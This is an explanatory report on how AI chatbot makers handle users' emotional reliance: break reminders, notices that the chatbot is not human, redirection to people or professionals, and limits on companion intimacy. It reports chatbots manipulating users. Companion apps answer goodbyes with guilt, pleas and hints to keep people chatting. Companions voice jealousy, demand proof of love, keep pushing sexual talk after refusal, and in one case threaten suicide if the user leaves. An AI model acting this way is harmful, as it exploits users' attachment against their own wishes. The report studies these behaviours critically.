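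Lowering the threshold to 15 minutes would reach the husband but also almost everyone else, and people who see a notice every day soon learn to close it without reading it. It would be better to combine time with some sign of what the conversation is about, so that an hour of nightly confiding counts for more than an hour of debugging. To do this, the company must run a classifier over people's most private messages and decide what to do when it is wrong.

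A reminder still suits a few users, such as someone who meant to chat for ten minutes and lost track of time. Some of the teenagers in the Drexel study who couldn't cut down might also welcome a prompt, or better still, a limit they could set earlier in the day and not undo that night. Claude's settings allow users to set up prompts, but not limits of this kind.

### Telling users that it is a machine

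A notice that the chatbot is not human can correct a false belief, such as a child's belief that a character is a real person typing, or remind someone who knows the truth but has stopped thinking about it. Character.AI has replaced a small disclaimer with a longer explanation. ChatGPT for Teens has "product cues that consistently identify ChatGPT as AI", according to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026). Copilot puts this notice and a break reminder in one box: "Copilot is an AI, but you're not." California requires a notice combining the two at least every three hours for users known to be minors.

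In a February 2026 opinion paper in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences*, Linnea Laestadius, a public health researcher at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, and Celeste Campos-Castillo, who studies media at Michigan State University, dispute the value of such rules. In UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful*, Laestadius says it would be a mistake to assume that mandatory reminders will greatly reduce risks for people "who knowingly seek out a chatbot for conversation". These users already know that the chatbot is not human.

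People can become attached to a chatbot they know is not human. The man whose heart rate rose with his ChatGPT partner knew what it was, and even the closest group in Sahandi and Banks's survey did not firmly believe that an AI could feel. If attachment does not depend on a false belief, telling people that the chatbot is not human will not undo it.

The two researchers also argue that the notices can hurt. People who turn to a chatbot because they have nobody else may be reminded of that when they are told it isn't human. The risk probably depends on the subject, and the same notice may do less harm in a less emotional conversation, according to UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots could be harmful, researchers say*. Campos-Castillo also warns that a user who accepts that the chatbot belongs to another reality may wish to join it there. She points out that a young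 person who died by suicide expressed such a wish in their final message.

The claim that the notices do damage is much less well supported than the claim that they may do little for people who already know the chatbot is not human. The paper is an opinion piece, and one message, however terrible, cannot show that a notice caused or strengthened the wish. MSUToday (2026) reports that the researchers want studies of how reminders affect the formation of emotional dependence and which phrasing works best.

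Defenders of the notices can reply that people may know a chatbot is not human without keeping it in mind, just as they flinch at films they know to be fiction. A woman about to cut off her sister on a chatbot's advice might reconsider if a notice reminded her where the advice came from. Some users also do believe the chatbot is human, including young children and people who are losing touch with reality. They need the information, and removing the notices to spare lonely users would leave them worse off.

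Both sides could accept a notice that appears at the start of a conversation, or when a user's messages suggest that she thinks she is talking to a person. It would inform the users who need it and would rarely interrupt someone who is confiding in the chatbot. A notice on a fixed timer appears whether the user is doing algebra or describing a funeral. Combining it with a break reminder also makes its effects harder to study, because if users feel worse afterwards, researchers can't tell whether the suggestion to take a break or the statement that the chatbot is not human upset them.

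Notices could also tell users that chatbots tend to agree with them and have only their side of a story. The student who dropped her friends for a companion character knows that the character is software, but she may never have considered either of these points. A notice that included them would at least give her something she could check by calling one of her friends.

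## Steering users towards other people and professional help

Redirection is a reply that encourages the user to turn to other people or to professional help. Unlike a break reminder, which is triggered by time spent, it responds to what the user has written. It could reach a husband who confides in a chatbot for twenty minutes a night without interrupting a novelist who works on dialogue for five hours. But the model has to interpret the husband's message correctly, and a badly judged reply may hurt him more than a badly timed pop-up would, because it comes from the chatbot he confides in.

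### From a sign to a reply

OpenAI writes detailed guides to sensitive conversations, called taxonomies, to teach its models which replies it wants and which it doesn't. It has also had clinicians write ideal answers to difficult messages. A chatbot still doesn't follow a fixed checklist before it redirects someone. A good reply involves several judgements, and the model can get any of them wrong.

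The model first has to detect a sign of reliance. Suppose that after a bad shift, the nurse who moved to a new city writes that ChatGPT is the only one who understands her. She may mean it, or she may be tired and exaggerating. The remark is more worrying if she mentioned an hour earlier that she no longer returns her sister's calls.

The model then has to judge how serious the sign is. A preference for chatbots is a mild sign. Lost friends, missed work or failed attempts to stop are more serious, and a risk of suicide needs an immediate response whether or not the user relies on the chatbot. The table shows how replies might vary with severity. OpenAI has published a rule or a sample reply for every row except the fourth, which is an illustration.

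| What the user writes | What a proportionate reply does |
|---|---|
| She feels a little lonely tonight | Offers to talk and asks what would help |
| She prefers talking to AIs | Stays warm, declines to replace people and asks why |
| She may stop talking to all her friends | Suggests telling them how she feels, or talking to someone else she trusts |
| She has slept badly and missed shifts for weeks | Suggests a doctor or therapist and offers to help her prepare |
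| She intends to kill herself | Acknowledges her feelings and gives a crisis line at once |

When a user expresses suicidal intent, OpenAI trains ChatGPT to refer them to the 988 hotline in the United States, Samaritans in Britain and a directory of helplines elsewhere. A crisis line would be a poor referral for someone who just finds chatbots easier to talk to than colleagues.

The last step is to follow up. If the nurse says she will ring her sister on Sunday, a good reply on Monday asks how the call went. If it went badly, repeating the suggestion would be insensitive, and asking about a colleague she likes might be better. The model can only follow up if Sunday's plan is in the same conversation or available through the memory feature.

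### What the developers' rules say

ChatGPT's redirection is based on a section headed "Respect real-world ties" in OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave. The assistant should "support the user's connection to the wider world", even if the user sees it as a kind of companion. It must not enter into a relationship that undermines the user's "capacity or desire for meaningful human interactions and interpersonal relationships", or "proactively escalate emotional closeness" through undue familiarity or flirtation. It should help users handle the world for themselves instead of making their decisions for them.

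This wording dates from 27 October 2025, when OpenAI added the section. The company revised the Spec in December 2025 and August 2026. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describe new guidance for teenagers and smaller edits in both revisions, but mention no change to this section.

The section has "root" authority, the highest level in the Spec, so neither users nor companies that build apps on OpenAI's models can switch it off. OpenAI concedes that its released models do not yet fully follow the Spec.

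The rule doesn't require the assistant to mention other people every time someone is sad. In one of the Spec's examples, a user says he is feeling a little lonely tonight. In the approved reply, the assistant offers to talk about whatever is on his mind or about something else, and asks what would help most, without mentioning friends or a therapist. In the reply that OpenAI marks as a violation, the assistant says it wishes it could hold him and calls him special.

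In another example, a user asks whether it is okay that he is developing romantic feelings for the assistant. The approved reply says it is, provided the feelings don't affect his real-life relationships or lead him to withdraw from what matters to him. This is close to the distinction between healthy reliance and harmful dependence, but the reply leaves the user to apply it instead of asking whether he has withdrawn from anyone. The student who dropped her friends for a companion character could conclude from this reply that she was fine, since she thinks she is better off without them.

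The Spec's examples for this section also stop after a single reply, so they give the model little guidance for when the user rejects a suggestion or comes back the next day with the same problem.

In Claude's constitution, Askell and Carlsmith leave more to the model's judgement. When someone relies on Claude for emotional support, Claude can provide it while showing that it cares about the person having "other beneficial sources of support". They use "Always recommend professional help when discussing emotional topics" as an example of a fixed rule that can go wrong. They worry that narrow training can have broad effects. A model that learned to follow the rule even when it didn't serve the user might come to see itself as something that "cares more about covering myself" than about the user's needs. They present this as Anthropic's current understanding, not as a measured result, and it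 concerns what the model learns more than how users feel. Users who get the same referral every night may well come to a similar view of the chatbot's motives.

The two documents would often lead to the same reply, but they can differ when a user is content with a harmful habit. OpenAI forbids a certain kind of relationship, whatever the user thinks of it. Anthropic asks whether the user would, on reflection, endorse the reliance, and the student currently endorses hers. The constitution lists "fostering isolation" among the things that people commonly see as corrosive, so Claude could still redirect her, but it would have to weigh that against her own view of her life.

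OpenAI's version is easier to audit because a grader can compare a reply to the Spec's approved and rejected examples. Anthropic acknowledges in its constitution that clear rules make violations easier to identify. In a post on its users' well-being, Anthropic says that Claude should respond with empathy and be honest about its limitations as an AI, but the measures it describes concern suicide and self-harm, and sycophancy, whereas OpenAI tests for emotional reliance separately.

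### OpenAI's sample reply, sentence by sentence

When OpenAI announced those tests, it published a sample reply to a user who says he likes talking to AIs more than to real people. Each of the reply's five sentences has a different purpose.

The opening sentence thanks him for a kind remark and says that the chatbot is "really glad" he enjoys their conversations. This accepts his liking for the chatbot without embarrassing him, but it also expresses a feeling, which fits poorly with OpenAI's other guidance. *Some thoughts on human-AI relationships*, an essay by an OpenAI employee on the blog reservoirsamples, says that OpenAI doesn't want the model to present itself as having its own feelings. OpenAI now also says that ChatGPT should not imply to users under 18 that it has any feelings. An adult would probably take "really glad" as ordinary politeness, but a lonely 14-year-old might believe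 that the chatbot has feelings.

The chatbot then says, "I'm here to add to the good things people give you, not replace them." This tells the user that it won't be a substitute for other people but is still willing to talk. However, it implies that people give this user good things, which is false if he has nobody.

The third sentence is an argument for turning to people, who can surprise him, challenge him and show care in ways that go beyond a screen. Mentioning challenge is a good choice because chatbots tend to agree with their users. But if his classmates bully him, he may not want more surprises or challenges from people.

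In the fourth sentence, the chatbot offers to be there "anytime" he wants to think out loud or just talk, and adds that he deserves connection with others too. "Deserve" is kind because it presents company as something owed to him, whereas "need" or "should" might have sounded like criticism. The offer is more doubtful, because constant availability, which no friend can match, is one of the main things that make chatbots easy to rely on.

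The reply ends by asking what makes these conversations feel easier or better than talking to people. This is its most useful sentence, because the user's answer would show how serious the matter is. He might say that he had a dull time at a party, that he stammers, or that his wife mocks him when he speaks, and each calls for a different response. The question would probably do more good at the beginning, before the chatbot has made assumptions about the people in his life. But it also invites him to list the chatbot's advantages and send another message. Asking about someone he used to enjoy talking to would direct his attention to other people.

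The reply is right not to suggest a therapist, since preferring chatbots isn't a symptom. A cold reply might read: "I am a language model and cannot form relationships. Please contact a mental health professional." This could be accurate, but a user who had complimented the chatbot would learn only that he shouldn't have. The essay from inside OpenAI says the aim is to be clear about limits "without coming across as cold".

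A reply can also fail in the opposite way, by feeding the user's attachment. In the Spec's rejected answer to the user with romantic feelings, the assistant claims a "special connection" with him and says it sees him "like they never could". In another rejected answer, to a user who wants to give up on her friends, the assistant agrees that people can let her down and suggests focusing on "what you already have here with me". Both replies put the assistant in competition with other people. They would probably please the user more than the sample reply would, at least in the short term.

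### Routing, trusted contacts and parental alerts

The quality of redirection also depends on which model writes the reply. In 2025 ChatGPT used a router, a program that chooses between models, to send sensitive parts of conversations to slower reasoning models. On 3 October 2025 OpenAI began sending them to an updated GPT-5 Instant instead, saying that it now handled such questions as well as the reasoning models and replied faster. The change applied to the automatic setting and to any non-reasoning model, so someone who had chosen GPT-4o could get some replies from a different model. ChatGPT would tell users which model was active if they asked.

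OpenAI retired GPT-4o and GPT-5 Instant from ChatGPT in February 2026, which ended that routing arrangement. Its 2026 release notes don't say which model now receives sensitive conversations. Routing lets a company improve one model's replies and use them everywhere. But a user who is fond of another model's manner may notice the tone change just after disclosing something painful, and take it as emotional withdrawal.

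A trusted contact is someone the user names in advance, whom the service can help to reach in a crisis. In August 2025 OpenAI was exploring one-click messages or calls to such contacts, with suggested wording to make it easier to start the conversation. It was also considering an opt-in feature that would let ChatGPT contact the person directly in severe cases. Another idea was a network of licensed therapists whom people could reach through ChatGPT before they were in acute crisis.

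People who have been out of touch for a year often don't know how to begin, and suggested wording could help. Automatic contact is riskier, because a user may have named her partner as her contact months before she writes about his violence. Letting her change the contact easily and telling her before sending anything reduces that danger but may slow the response in an emergency.

For teenagers, the contact is usually a parent. Parents who link their account to a teenager's can receive safety notifications in what OpenAI calls limited high-risk situations. In August 2026, the company announced additional notifications about eating disorders and said it would limit what it shared. In that announcement, OpenAI didn't extend the alerts to emotional reliance or mention the emergency contact for teenagers that it had been exploring a year earlier.

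Leaving emotional reliance out of the alerts is probably sensible. A parent can act immediately on a warning about self-harm, but can do little about a message that their child seems too attached to ChatGPT except take it away. Such a message could also out a gay teenager who has confided only in the chatbot. The model can instead raise the subject with the teenager directly. OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) introduced principles for users aged 13 to 17. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, ChatGPT should follow these principles by encouraging the involvement of parents and other trusted adults when there is a credible risk.

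### How redirection fails

Repetition is perhaps the most familiar problem with referrals. A user who is told every night that she might consider talking to a professional learns to skip that paragraph, as people skip cookie notices. She may also learn which of her sentences trigger it. If she stops writing that she is lonely, the company's classifiers will find fewer signs of attachment and its figures will improve, although she is as lonely as before.

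Other users hear the suggestion as rejection. Someone who finally admits that he can't cope and gets a list of phone numbers in reply may conclude that he is too much trouble even for a machine. Laestadius and Campos-Castillo raised a similar concern about notices that a chatbot is not human. Both concerns are plausible but have little direct evidence behind them. The risk is presumably lower when the chatbot responds to what he said first, then suggests other people, and makes clear that he can keep talking.

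Redirection also assumes that the user has someone to turn to. Some of the people Vecchione and colleagues interviewed used a chatbot because they could no longer afford therapy, so advice to see a therapist doesn't give them a new option. The disabled man who sees only his carer has no friend to ring. A commentary in Psychiatric Times (2026) says that AI companions can reduce loneliness in people who are isolated or homebound, but that early evidence suggests replacing human company with them may make it harder to return to human relationships. A chatbot would therefore harm such a user by withholding company, but might gradually make the isolation worse if company is all it provides.

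Practical help seems more promising than encouragement in these cases. A general assistant can look for a clinic that charges according to income, find a charity that arranges visits, or draft a message to a friend the user hasn't seen for six years. The disabled man had told nobody that he would like visitors, so asking him what he missed would have revealed more than recommending that he connect with other people.

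Long conversations can make chatbots less reliable at directing users to other people or professional help, for at least two reasons. First, the effects of safety training can weaken. OpenAI has said that ChatGPT might correctly give a suicide hotline when someone first mentions intent, but after many messages give an answer that goes against its safeguards. The company later reported that newer models held up much better in long test conversations about self-harm, but that result doesn't cover reliance. Second, the model may lose access to earlier messages. According to the *Model Spec*, when a ChatGPT conversation becomes too long to process, the system cuts part of it, prioritising the newest and most relevant messages, and the user may not know. If the cut removes a remark that made later messages worrying, the model can no longer take that remark into account.

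False alarms are unavoidable when the sign being detected is rare. Suppose that 150 of every 100,000 users are harmfully dependent, and that a classifier catches 90% of them while wrongly flagging 1% of everyone else. It flags 135 dependent users and about 1,000 others, so nearly nine in ten of the people it flags aren't harmfully dependent. OpenAI says it tolerates some false positives in order to find a useful share of the relevant conversations. Clinicians also don't fully agree on the right reply, and their agreement ranged from 71% to 77% when they graded model responses about mental health, suicide and emotional reliance.

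The harm from a false alarm depends on what it triggers. If the chatbot asks the widower who talks about his late wife a friendly question about his daughter, he loses nothing and may enjoy answering. But if his daughter gets an automatic message that he is unwell, he may stop confiding in the chatbot and be annoyed with her as well. A company can therefore ask questions on weak evidence, but it should require much stronger evidence before it switches models, and stronger still before it contacts anyone.

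### Whether users act on referrals

Very little of the published evidence concerns what users do after a referral. OpenAI's estimate that an update cut undesirable replies about emotional reliance by about 80% is based on what the model wrote, as are the clinicians' grades. Neither measure shows whether users went on to contact friends or professionals.

Chat logs provide limited evidence of whether users get outside help. Anthropic's (2025) study of how people use Claude for support, advice and companionship included a definition of "referral" and a prompt for labelling it. Such a label can show how often a chatbot suggests outside help, but not whether a user made an appointment, unless she later says so in a chat. Users who report back are unlikely to be typical. A count of clicks on a crisis line has a similar limit, since a click doesn't show that anyone answered.

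In Nguyen and colleagues' transcripts, a chatbot recommended therapy to a woman who couldn't afford it. Her case shows one way a referral can fail, but not how often this happens. Trial data also suggest caution, because replies with many reminders of human connection were not associated with less dependence.

A direct test of steering would assign users who show signs of reliance to different styles of reply for several weeks. One group might get general encouragement to see people, another a question about a particular person they had mentioned, and a third practical help with finding a therapist or writing a message. A comparison group would get equally warm replies that didn't suggest outside help. In an emergency, every group would get the number of a crisis line. Researchers would then ask all participants, including those who had stopped using the chatbot, whom they had contacted,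 whether the person responded and whether they had wanted help they couldn't get. They should also ask about use of other chatbots, since someone who feels rejected by ChatGPT can switch to a companion app that doesn't encourage them to see friends.

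## Limits on companion-style intimacy and the effects of imposing them

An intimacy limit restricts the closeness a chatbot may express or act out. Unlike redirection, which adds a suggestion to a reply, it removes content the chatbot would otherwise have written. New users may never notice the limit, since they haven't used the chatbot without it. But someone who already has a chatbot partner when the company introduces the limit can suddenly lose that partner.

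Companies can limit six kinds of closeness, listed here from mild to strong. Most of the examples come from Chen and Hiniker's *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026), a study of 16 young adults who had dated chatbots.

- Pet names, such as the "baby" that a companion on xAI's chatbot Grok used for a 19-year-old man.
- Declared affection, as when a Character.AI character told a woman that she was the most important person in his life.
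- Claims of feelings or needs, such as a companion's repeated demand that its user prove she loved it.
- Discouraging the user from leaving, for example with "You're leaving already?"
- Romantic role-play, in which the user and the chatbot act out dates, a proposal or a marriage.
- Sexual content, which includes erotic role-play and explicit images.

Harm doesn't follow the same order. A chatbot that pleads with a user to stay after they say goodbye is acting against the user's wishes, whereas one that writes a love scene at an adult's request is doing what the user asked.

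### Rules by product and age

OpenAI mainly restricts what ChatGPT does unprompted. Makers of companion chatbots sell closeness to adults, and some of them restrict it for minors.

| Product | Adults | Under 18 |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | No unprompted flirting, and no claims to have feelings of its own | No implied feelings, and safeguards on romantic and sexualized role-play |
| Character.AI | Open-ended chat, which some users turn into romance | No open-ended chat since November 2025 |
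| Replika | Partner and spouse settings for subscribers | Stricter age checks since 2023 |

The essay on reservoirsamples, whose author leads OpenAI's work on model behaviour, explains the reasoning behind the adult rules for ChatGPT. It argues that giving ChatGPT an invented backstory, romantic interests, a "fear" of death or a drive for self-preservation "would invite unhealthy dependence and confusion". The essay accepts small courtesies, such as answering "I'm doing well" when someone asks, because constant reminders that ChatGPT has no feelings become tiresome.

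Adults who want more intimacy than the limits allow can sometimes get it. Three of the people Chen and Hiniker interviewed had dated ChatGPT. When one of them complained that he was tired of studying, ChatGPT replied that it wondered whether he would stop talking to it once his life improved. The rule against claiming feelings evidently fails in some conversations.

In late 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that ChatGPT would offer erotica to verified adults from December, according to *Toward Safer (and Sexier) Chatbots*. The plan depended on telling adults from teenagers. On 18 December OpenAI was still in the early stages of releasing a model that estimates users' ages, and its announcement that day did not mention erotica. It is unclear whether adults have since received the feature. xAI had already introduced sexually explicit chatbots in July 2025. A month later, 44 state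 attorneys general warned xAI, Meta and OpenAI to restrict such material as far as possible.

When OpenAI isn't confident of someone's age, it applies the under-18 version of ChatGPT and gives adults a way to verify their age. This default protects teenagers who lie about their birthdays. But an adult whom the age model mistakes for a teenager may lose access to romantic role-play until they verify their age.

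Character.AI tightened its rules for minors in steps. *Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes a version for teenagers that kept the characters but restricted romantic and mature conversations. The company later capped teenagers' daily time in open-ended chat and then reduced it to zero, which made a separate romance rule for minors unnecessary.

### What the limits are meant to prevent

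A chatbot that claims to need its user gives them a reason to keep talking that is unrelated to their own interests. One woman in Chen and Hiniker's study came to believe that her companion might feel "alive" only while she was chatting with it. Each morning it repeatedly asked whether she really loved it, and she kept swearing that she did.

A companion's displays of jealousy can discourage users from seeing other people. Another woman's companion objected so strongly to her boyfriend that she began telling it he was her "boy best friend". While she was visiting him, the companion sent notifications to her phone asking why she was with someone else.

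Sexual content can also be unwelcome to adults. Two women told their AI companions to stop steering conversations towards sex, but both companions carried on, one of them after apologizing.

Some of these patterns may also make money. A third woman's companion "blocked" her whenever they argued, and she used up her free daily messages trying to win him back, then had to pay for more. Chen and Hiniker call designs like this "relationship-based deceptive patterns", which use people's impulse to look after a relationship to benefit the product. They worry that young adults who are still learning about intimacy will come to see possessiveness and begging as normal. That concern presumably applies even more to 14-year-olds, whom they did not study.

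### Chatbots that answer a goodbye with a reason to stay

*Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) measured how often companion chatbots discourage users from leaving and whether it works. The study first checked whether people say goodbye to chatbots. Between 11.5% and 23.2% of conversations in three collections contained a farewell, and the share passed half in some of the longest conversations. Heavy users are therefore the most likely to announce that they are leaving, which gives the chatbot an opportunity to respond.

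The researchers then audited six apps. GPT-4o played the user and exchanged four pairs of messages with a companion before the researchers sent a stock farewell such as "I think I'll log off now". They collected 200 replies from each app and looked for attempts to keep the user from leaving. They found such attempts in 59% of replies from PolyBuzz, 57% from Talkie, 31% from Replika, 26.5% from Character.AI and 13.5% from Chai. They found none from Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation. The paper's average of 37.4% excludes Flourish, and including it lowers the average to 31.2%.

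To test the effect on people, the team had 1,161 American adults chat for 15 minutes with a companion called Jessie and then say goodbye. Jessie answered with either a neutral goodbye or one of five manipulative replies, assigned at random. Participants could then leave immediately or keep chatting for up to ten minutes. The table combines the audit with this experiment. Cohen's *d* is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of individual results. By convention, 0.5 is a medium effect and 0.8 is a large one.

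| Jessie's reply to the goodbye | Share of manipulative replies in the audit | Average seconds stayed | Average messages sent | Effect on messages (*d*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral farewell | – | 16 | 0.2 | – |
| Hint that it has one more thing to say | 15.5% | 98 | 3.6 | 1.31 |
| Acted-out physical restraint | 13.4% | 63 | 1.6 | 0.61 |
| Pressure to answer | 19.8% | 55 | 1.5 | 0.67 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 34.2% | 43 | 1.0 | 0.53 |
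| Claim to need the user | 21.1% | 42 | 0.9 | 0.43 |

The audit also found a sixth tactic, ignoring the goodbye, which made up 3.2% of manipulative replies. The experiment did not include it. Some replies used more than one tactic.

Every manipulative reply kept people longer than the neutral one. The paper's reported increase of "up to 14×" sounds larger than it is, because the comparison group averaged only about a quarter of a message per person. The most effective reply kept people for an average of only 82 extra seconds. But participants had not used the chatbot, Jessie, before, so the effect could be larger among regular users, and even an extra minute at every goodbye would add up over a year.

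Curiosity explained much of the effect of the hint, and anger explained some of the extra messages after each of the five replies. Enjoyment didn't explain why people stayed. The researchers also read 250 conversations that continued past the goodbye. In about three-quarters of them the participant repeated that they were leaving, and in 43% the participant was polite, as when one told Jessie, "You take care of yourself too."

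In a repeat of the experiment with 1,160 people, the hint worked as well after five minutes of chat as after fifteen. The tactic therefore doesn't depend on attachment, and a limit that protected only heavily attached users would miss most of the people the tactic affects.

The hint is also the tactic that puts customers off least. In a final experiment, 1,137 people read one of the exchanges and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app. On a 100-point scale, the average was 43 after the hint, 46 after a neutral farewell, 70 after the claim of need and 74 after the acted-out restraint. Fear of losing customers may therefore lead companies to avoid the clingiest replies, but it gives them no reason to drop the hint, which is the most effective tactic. A rule against needy or possessive language would not cover the hint either.

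The audit is weaker evidence about the companies' intentions. Flourish is only one app, so its clean record gives limited support to De Freitas and colleagues' view that design goals shape these replies. A language model playing a lovesick character may well plead with the user to stay even if nobody designed it to retain users. Friends also say "You're leaving already?", so the category that made up a third of the total includes some fairly innocent replies. Every test conversation was short and new, so the audit can't show what these apps write to someone who has talked to the same companion for a year.

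#### Leaving for good

Chen and Hiniker's participants had longer relationships, some lasting more than a year. The researchers interviewed each of the 16 for about an hour, and 13 also shared excerpts from their chats. One woman decided to delete Replika after her exams because she no longer needed it, but the farewell conversation "made me second-guess everything". A man who wanted to leave Kindroid returned because its avatars waved and moved their mouths when they talked.

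In the worst case, a Character.AI character insulted a woman and objected to the dress she had chosen for a party. When she tried to break up, it wrote that it would kill itself if she left. She knew it wasn't a person but was frightened anyway, and she is now afraid to try another relationship with an AI.

A user had created this character from someone in a book who had a mental illness, and the threat may have fit the story. Training a model not to claim needs of its own won't necessarily stop it from writing such lines for a character, so a platform that hosts user-made characters needs a rule that overrides their scripts when someone wants to leave.

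The study had 16 participants, some of whom the researchers approached because they had posted publicly about their relationships. The participants also chose which chats to share. The study therefore can't show how common any of this is, but it does show that the tactics from the audit occur in real relationships, sometimes in more severe forms. Chen and Hiniker recommend that companions accept a break-up gracefully, match the user's level of intimacy instead of raising it, and stop ending every message with a question.

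### When a company withdraws closeness

On 3 February 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered Replika to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that minors could access sexual content. *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024) describes what followed. Replika's parent company, Luka, tightened its age checks and removed erotic role-play, a paid feature, for users worldwide without telling them first. Companions that had flirted the day before now replied, "let's change the subject". Users wrote about heartbreak and sexual rejection, and moderators of a Reddit forum posted links to suicide prevention hotlines. On 24 March, Luka let users who had joined before 1 February return to the earlier version.

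The loss hurt partly because these users felt so close to their companions. In a survey of 101 people from Replika forums, the average respondent rated their relationship with Replika as closer and more satisfying than their relationship with a close friend, but less so than with a close family member. Another 120 users rated how much they would mourn various permanent losses on a 100-point scale, giving Replika 64, a pet 75 and a favourite brand 47. Forum members are probably more attached to Replika than other customers are, so these figures may not represent customers in general.

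The withdrawal of GPT-4o involved a general assistant and had nothing to do with sex. In early August 2025 OpenAI made GPT-5 the default model in ChatGPT and cut off most users' access to GPT-4o. OpenAI had advertised GPT-5, but GPT-4o disappeared without warning, according to Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash*. In a Reddit post that received 10,000 upvotes, one user wrote that GPT-4o had helped them through anxiety and depression. Within days Altman promised to bring it back, and it returned as an older model that users could choose. OpenAI scheduled its final shutdown for 13 February 2026, about six months after its return, according to The Decoder's *New research suggests AI model updates are now "significant social events"*.

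*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) examined the #Keep4o protest. The Decoder reports that about 27% of the study's 1,482 posts showed emotional attachment, and that the study found the forced switch, more than attachment alone, mainly drove the protest. In *The GPT-4o Shock Emotional Attachment to AI Models*, Naito (2025) collected 150 posts from 8 and 9 August and found that those in Japanese mostly described loss, while those in English had more anger, criticism and jokes.

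Despite its cooler manner, GPT-5 recommended talking to a human half as often as o3, an earlier OpenAI model, when users shared vulnerabilities. The Washington Post's *ChatGPT-5 hasn't fully fixed its most concerning problem* reports this result from a test by the AI company Hugging Face with more than 350 prompts. A company that makes its chatbot less warm therefore can't assume that it has reduced reliance in any useful way, because lonely users may get less comfort without being directed to other people.

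#### What 54,861 Reddit posts show

A study in *Nature Human Behaviour*, summarized in Harvard Gazette's *Chatbot attachment issues*, compared the two events. De Freitas and his colleagues collected 54,861 posts from Reddit forums about Replika and ChatGPT, covering the 30 days before and after each change. They classified each post as positive, neutral or negative and looked for expressions of loss and mentions of mental health.

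| Forum | Negative posts before | Negative posts after | Share of attachment-loss posts that mentioned mental health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replika | 13% | 38% | About 20% |
| ChatGPT | 20% | 33% | About 15% |

Users of both products wrote that their chatbot was "gone" or had become "someone else". *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) reports that people who wrote about the chatbot as an attachment partner more often showed signs of poor mental health and more often wanted the old version back.

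These percentages describe posts, and the people who write them are self-selecting. De Freitas says that Reddit users are more likely to be heavy users, and that the study captured only language and did not assess anyone clinically. Upset people also have more reason to post. In the earlier Replika paper, De Freitas and colleagues found that average daily posts rose from 93 to 374 after the change, so some of the increase in negativity may come from people who previously had no reason to write.

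The last column of the table covers only posts that expressed attachment-related loss. Among all 12,793 posts in the earlier paper, the share with mental health terms rose fivefold but remained small, going from 0.13% (4 posts) to 0.65% (63 posts). The researchers also read 100 posts that their software had labelled as sad. Sixty linked sadness to changes in Replika, and 40 described a total loss of the companion. Many users were evidently grieving, but the software's counts are approximate.

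The larger rise on the Replika forum fits the view that withdrawal hurts more when the relationship is more intimate, but the two events also differed in other ways. Replika's companions rejected advances they had previously accepted, while ChatGPT users got a different model. The ChatGPT forum also included many people who cared mainly about coding or price.

#### Thirty disruptions

Do and colleagues compiled a list of 30 changes that interrupted people's relationships with a chatbot, made on 19 platforms between February 2023 and May 2026. Safety or compliance was a reason for half of them. In 20 cases the company gave users no adequate explanation beforehand, and in 22 it offered no practical help, such as a way to export conversations or keep using the old model.

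Companies did especially badly when they restricted what users could say or act out, as most intimacy limits do. None of the five restrictions of this kind on the list came with adequate notice, and only one came with practical help. One was ChatGPT's routing of sensitive conversations to other models, which some users complained interrupted conversations with the model they preferred.

For 19 of the events, the researchers also analysed 7.1 million Reddit posts and comments, from 90 days before each change to 14 days after it. They used three unrelated forums, including one about films, to control for wider shifts in mood. Expressions of anxiety, stress and suicidal thoughts rose at the time of the change, as did the emotional intensity of grief-related language. Responses tended to be worse when users lost a way of relating to the chatbot and when the company gave them no practical help.

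The study is stronger evidence than a before-and-after count on one forum because it uses several events and comparison forums. Its weak point is that the classifiers were trained to recognize distress from forums such as r/depression and r/SuicideWatch, so they might flag a user who writes that a company "killed" his companion but is not at risk himself. The study also covers only two weeks after each change, so it can't show how long the distress lasted or whether some people were eventually better off.

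### Adult choice and protection

Some users of romantic chatbots object to intimacy limits on principle. One reader of the reservoirsamples essay replied that people in these relationships are "adults with agency", and that age checks could address specific risks without making everyone's conversations blander. The reader also argued that OpenAI has no reason to interfere if a model is only code, but the limits exist to protect the user, who can be harmed whatever the model is.

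An early study of Replika users, described in Scientific American, found that many felt less alone and valued a companion that listened without judging. An autistic participant in Chen and Hiniker's study said that his companion helped his mental health and was well worth $40. The disabled man who sees only his carer could have similar reasons to want a chatbot that calls him "love". Banning chatbots from showing affection would take away a daily comfort without giving him any more human company.

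Some of the dangers of companion chatbots also have little to do with closeness. The same study of Replika found that the app, which then ran on older technology, had told one user that killing themselves would be a good thing. A rule against romance would not have prevented that reply, though a rule about suicide might have.

The autonomy argument is strongest for affection and role-play that an adult has asked for. It does not justify a companion that keeps bringing up sex after its user has said no, or that pleads with her when she says goodbye, because those replies override her choice. Companies could ban both behaviours for everyone with little loss of adult freedom. The student who dropped her friends is a harder case because she likes her companion's affection and would refuse any limit on it. Barring the companion from disparaging her friends would address the most likely cause of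 harm without taking away the affection.

Minors have a weaker claim than adults to choose for themselves, and legislators have begun to restrict sexual content for them. But restrictions can harm minors too. Do and colleagues cite research showing that Character.AI's ban on open-ended chat was highly distressing for some of the young people who lost access. The ban may still have been right if it kept many others from becoming so attached, but nobody has measured both the distress it caused and the attachments it prevented. Companies can also apply a limit too broadly, as Replika did when adults in other countries lost their chatbot partners after Italy raised concerns about children.

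### Ways to soften a withdrawal

In an experiment by Kim and colleagues, cited by Do and colleagues, warning people before an immersive AI interaction ended reduced their sense of loss, particularly among those who were more attached. Advance notice alone may not be enough in practice. Soulmate gave its users about a week's notice before it shut down, which is little time to replace a main confidant. Most of the 58 users who answered a researcher's questions around that time found the loss emotionally complex, often describing it as a death.

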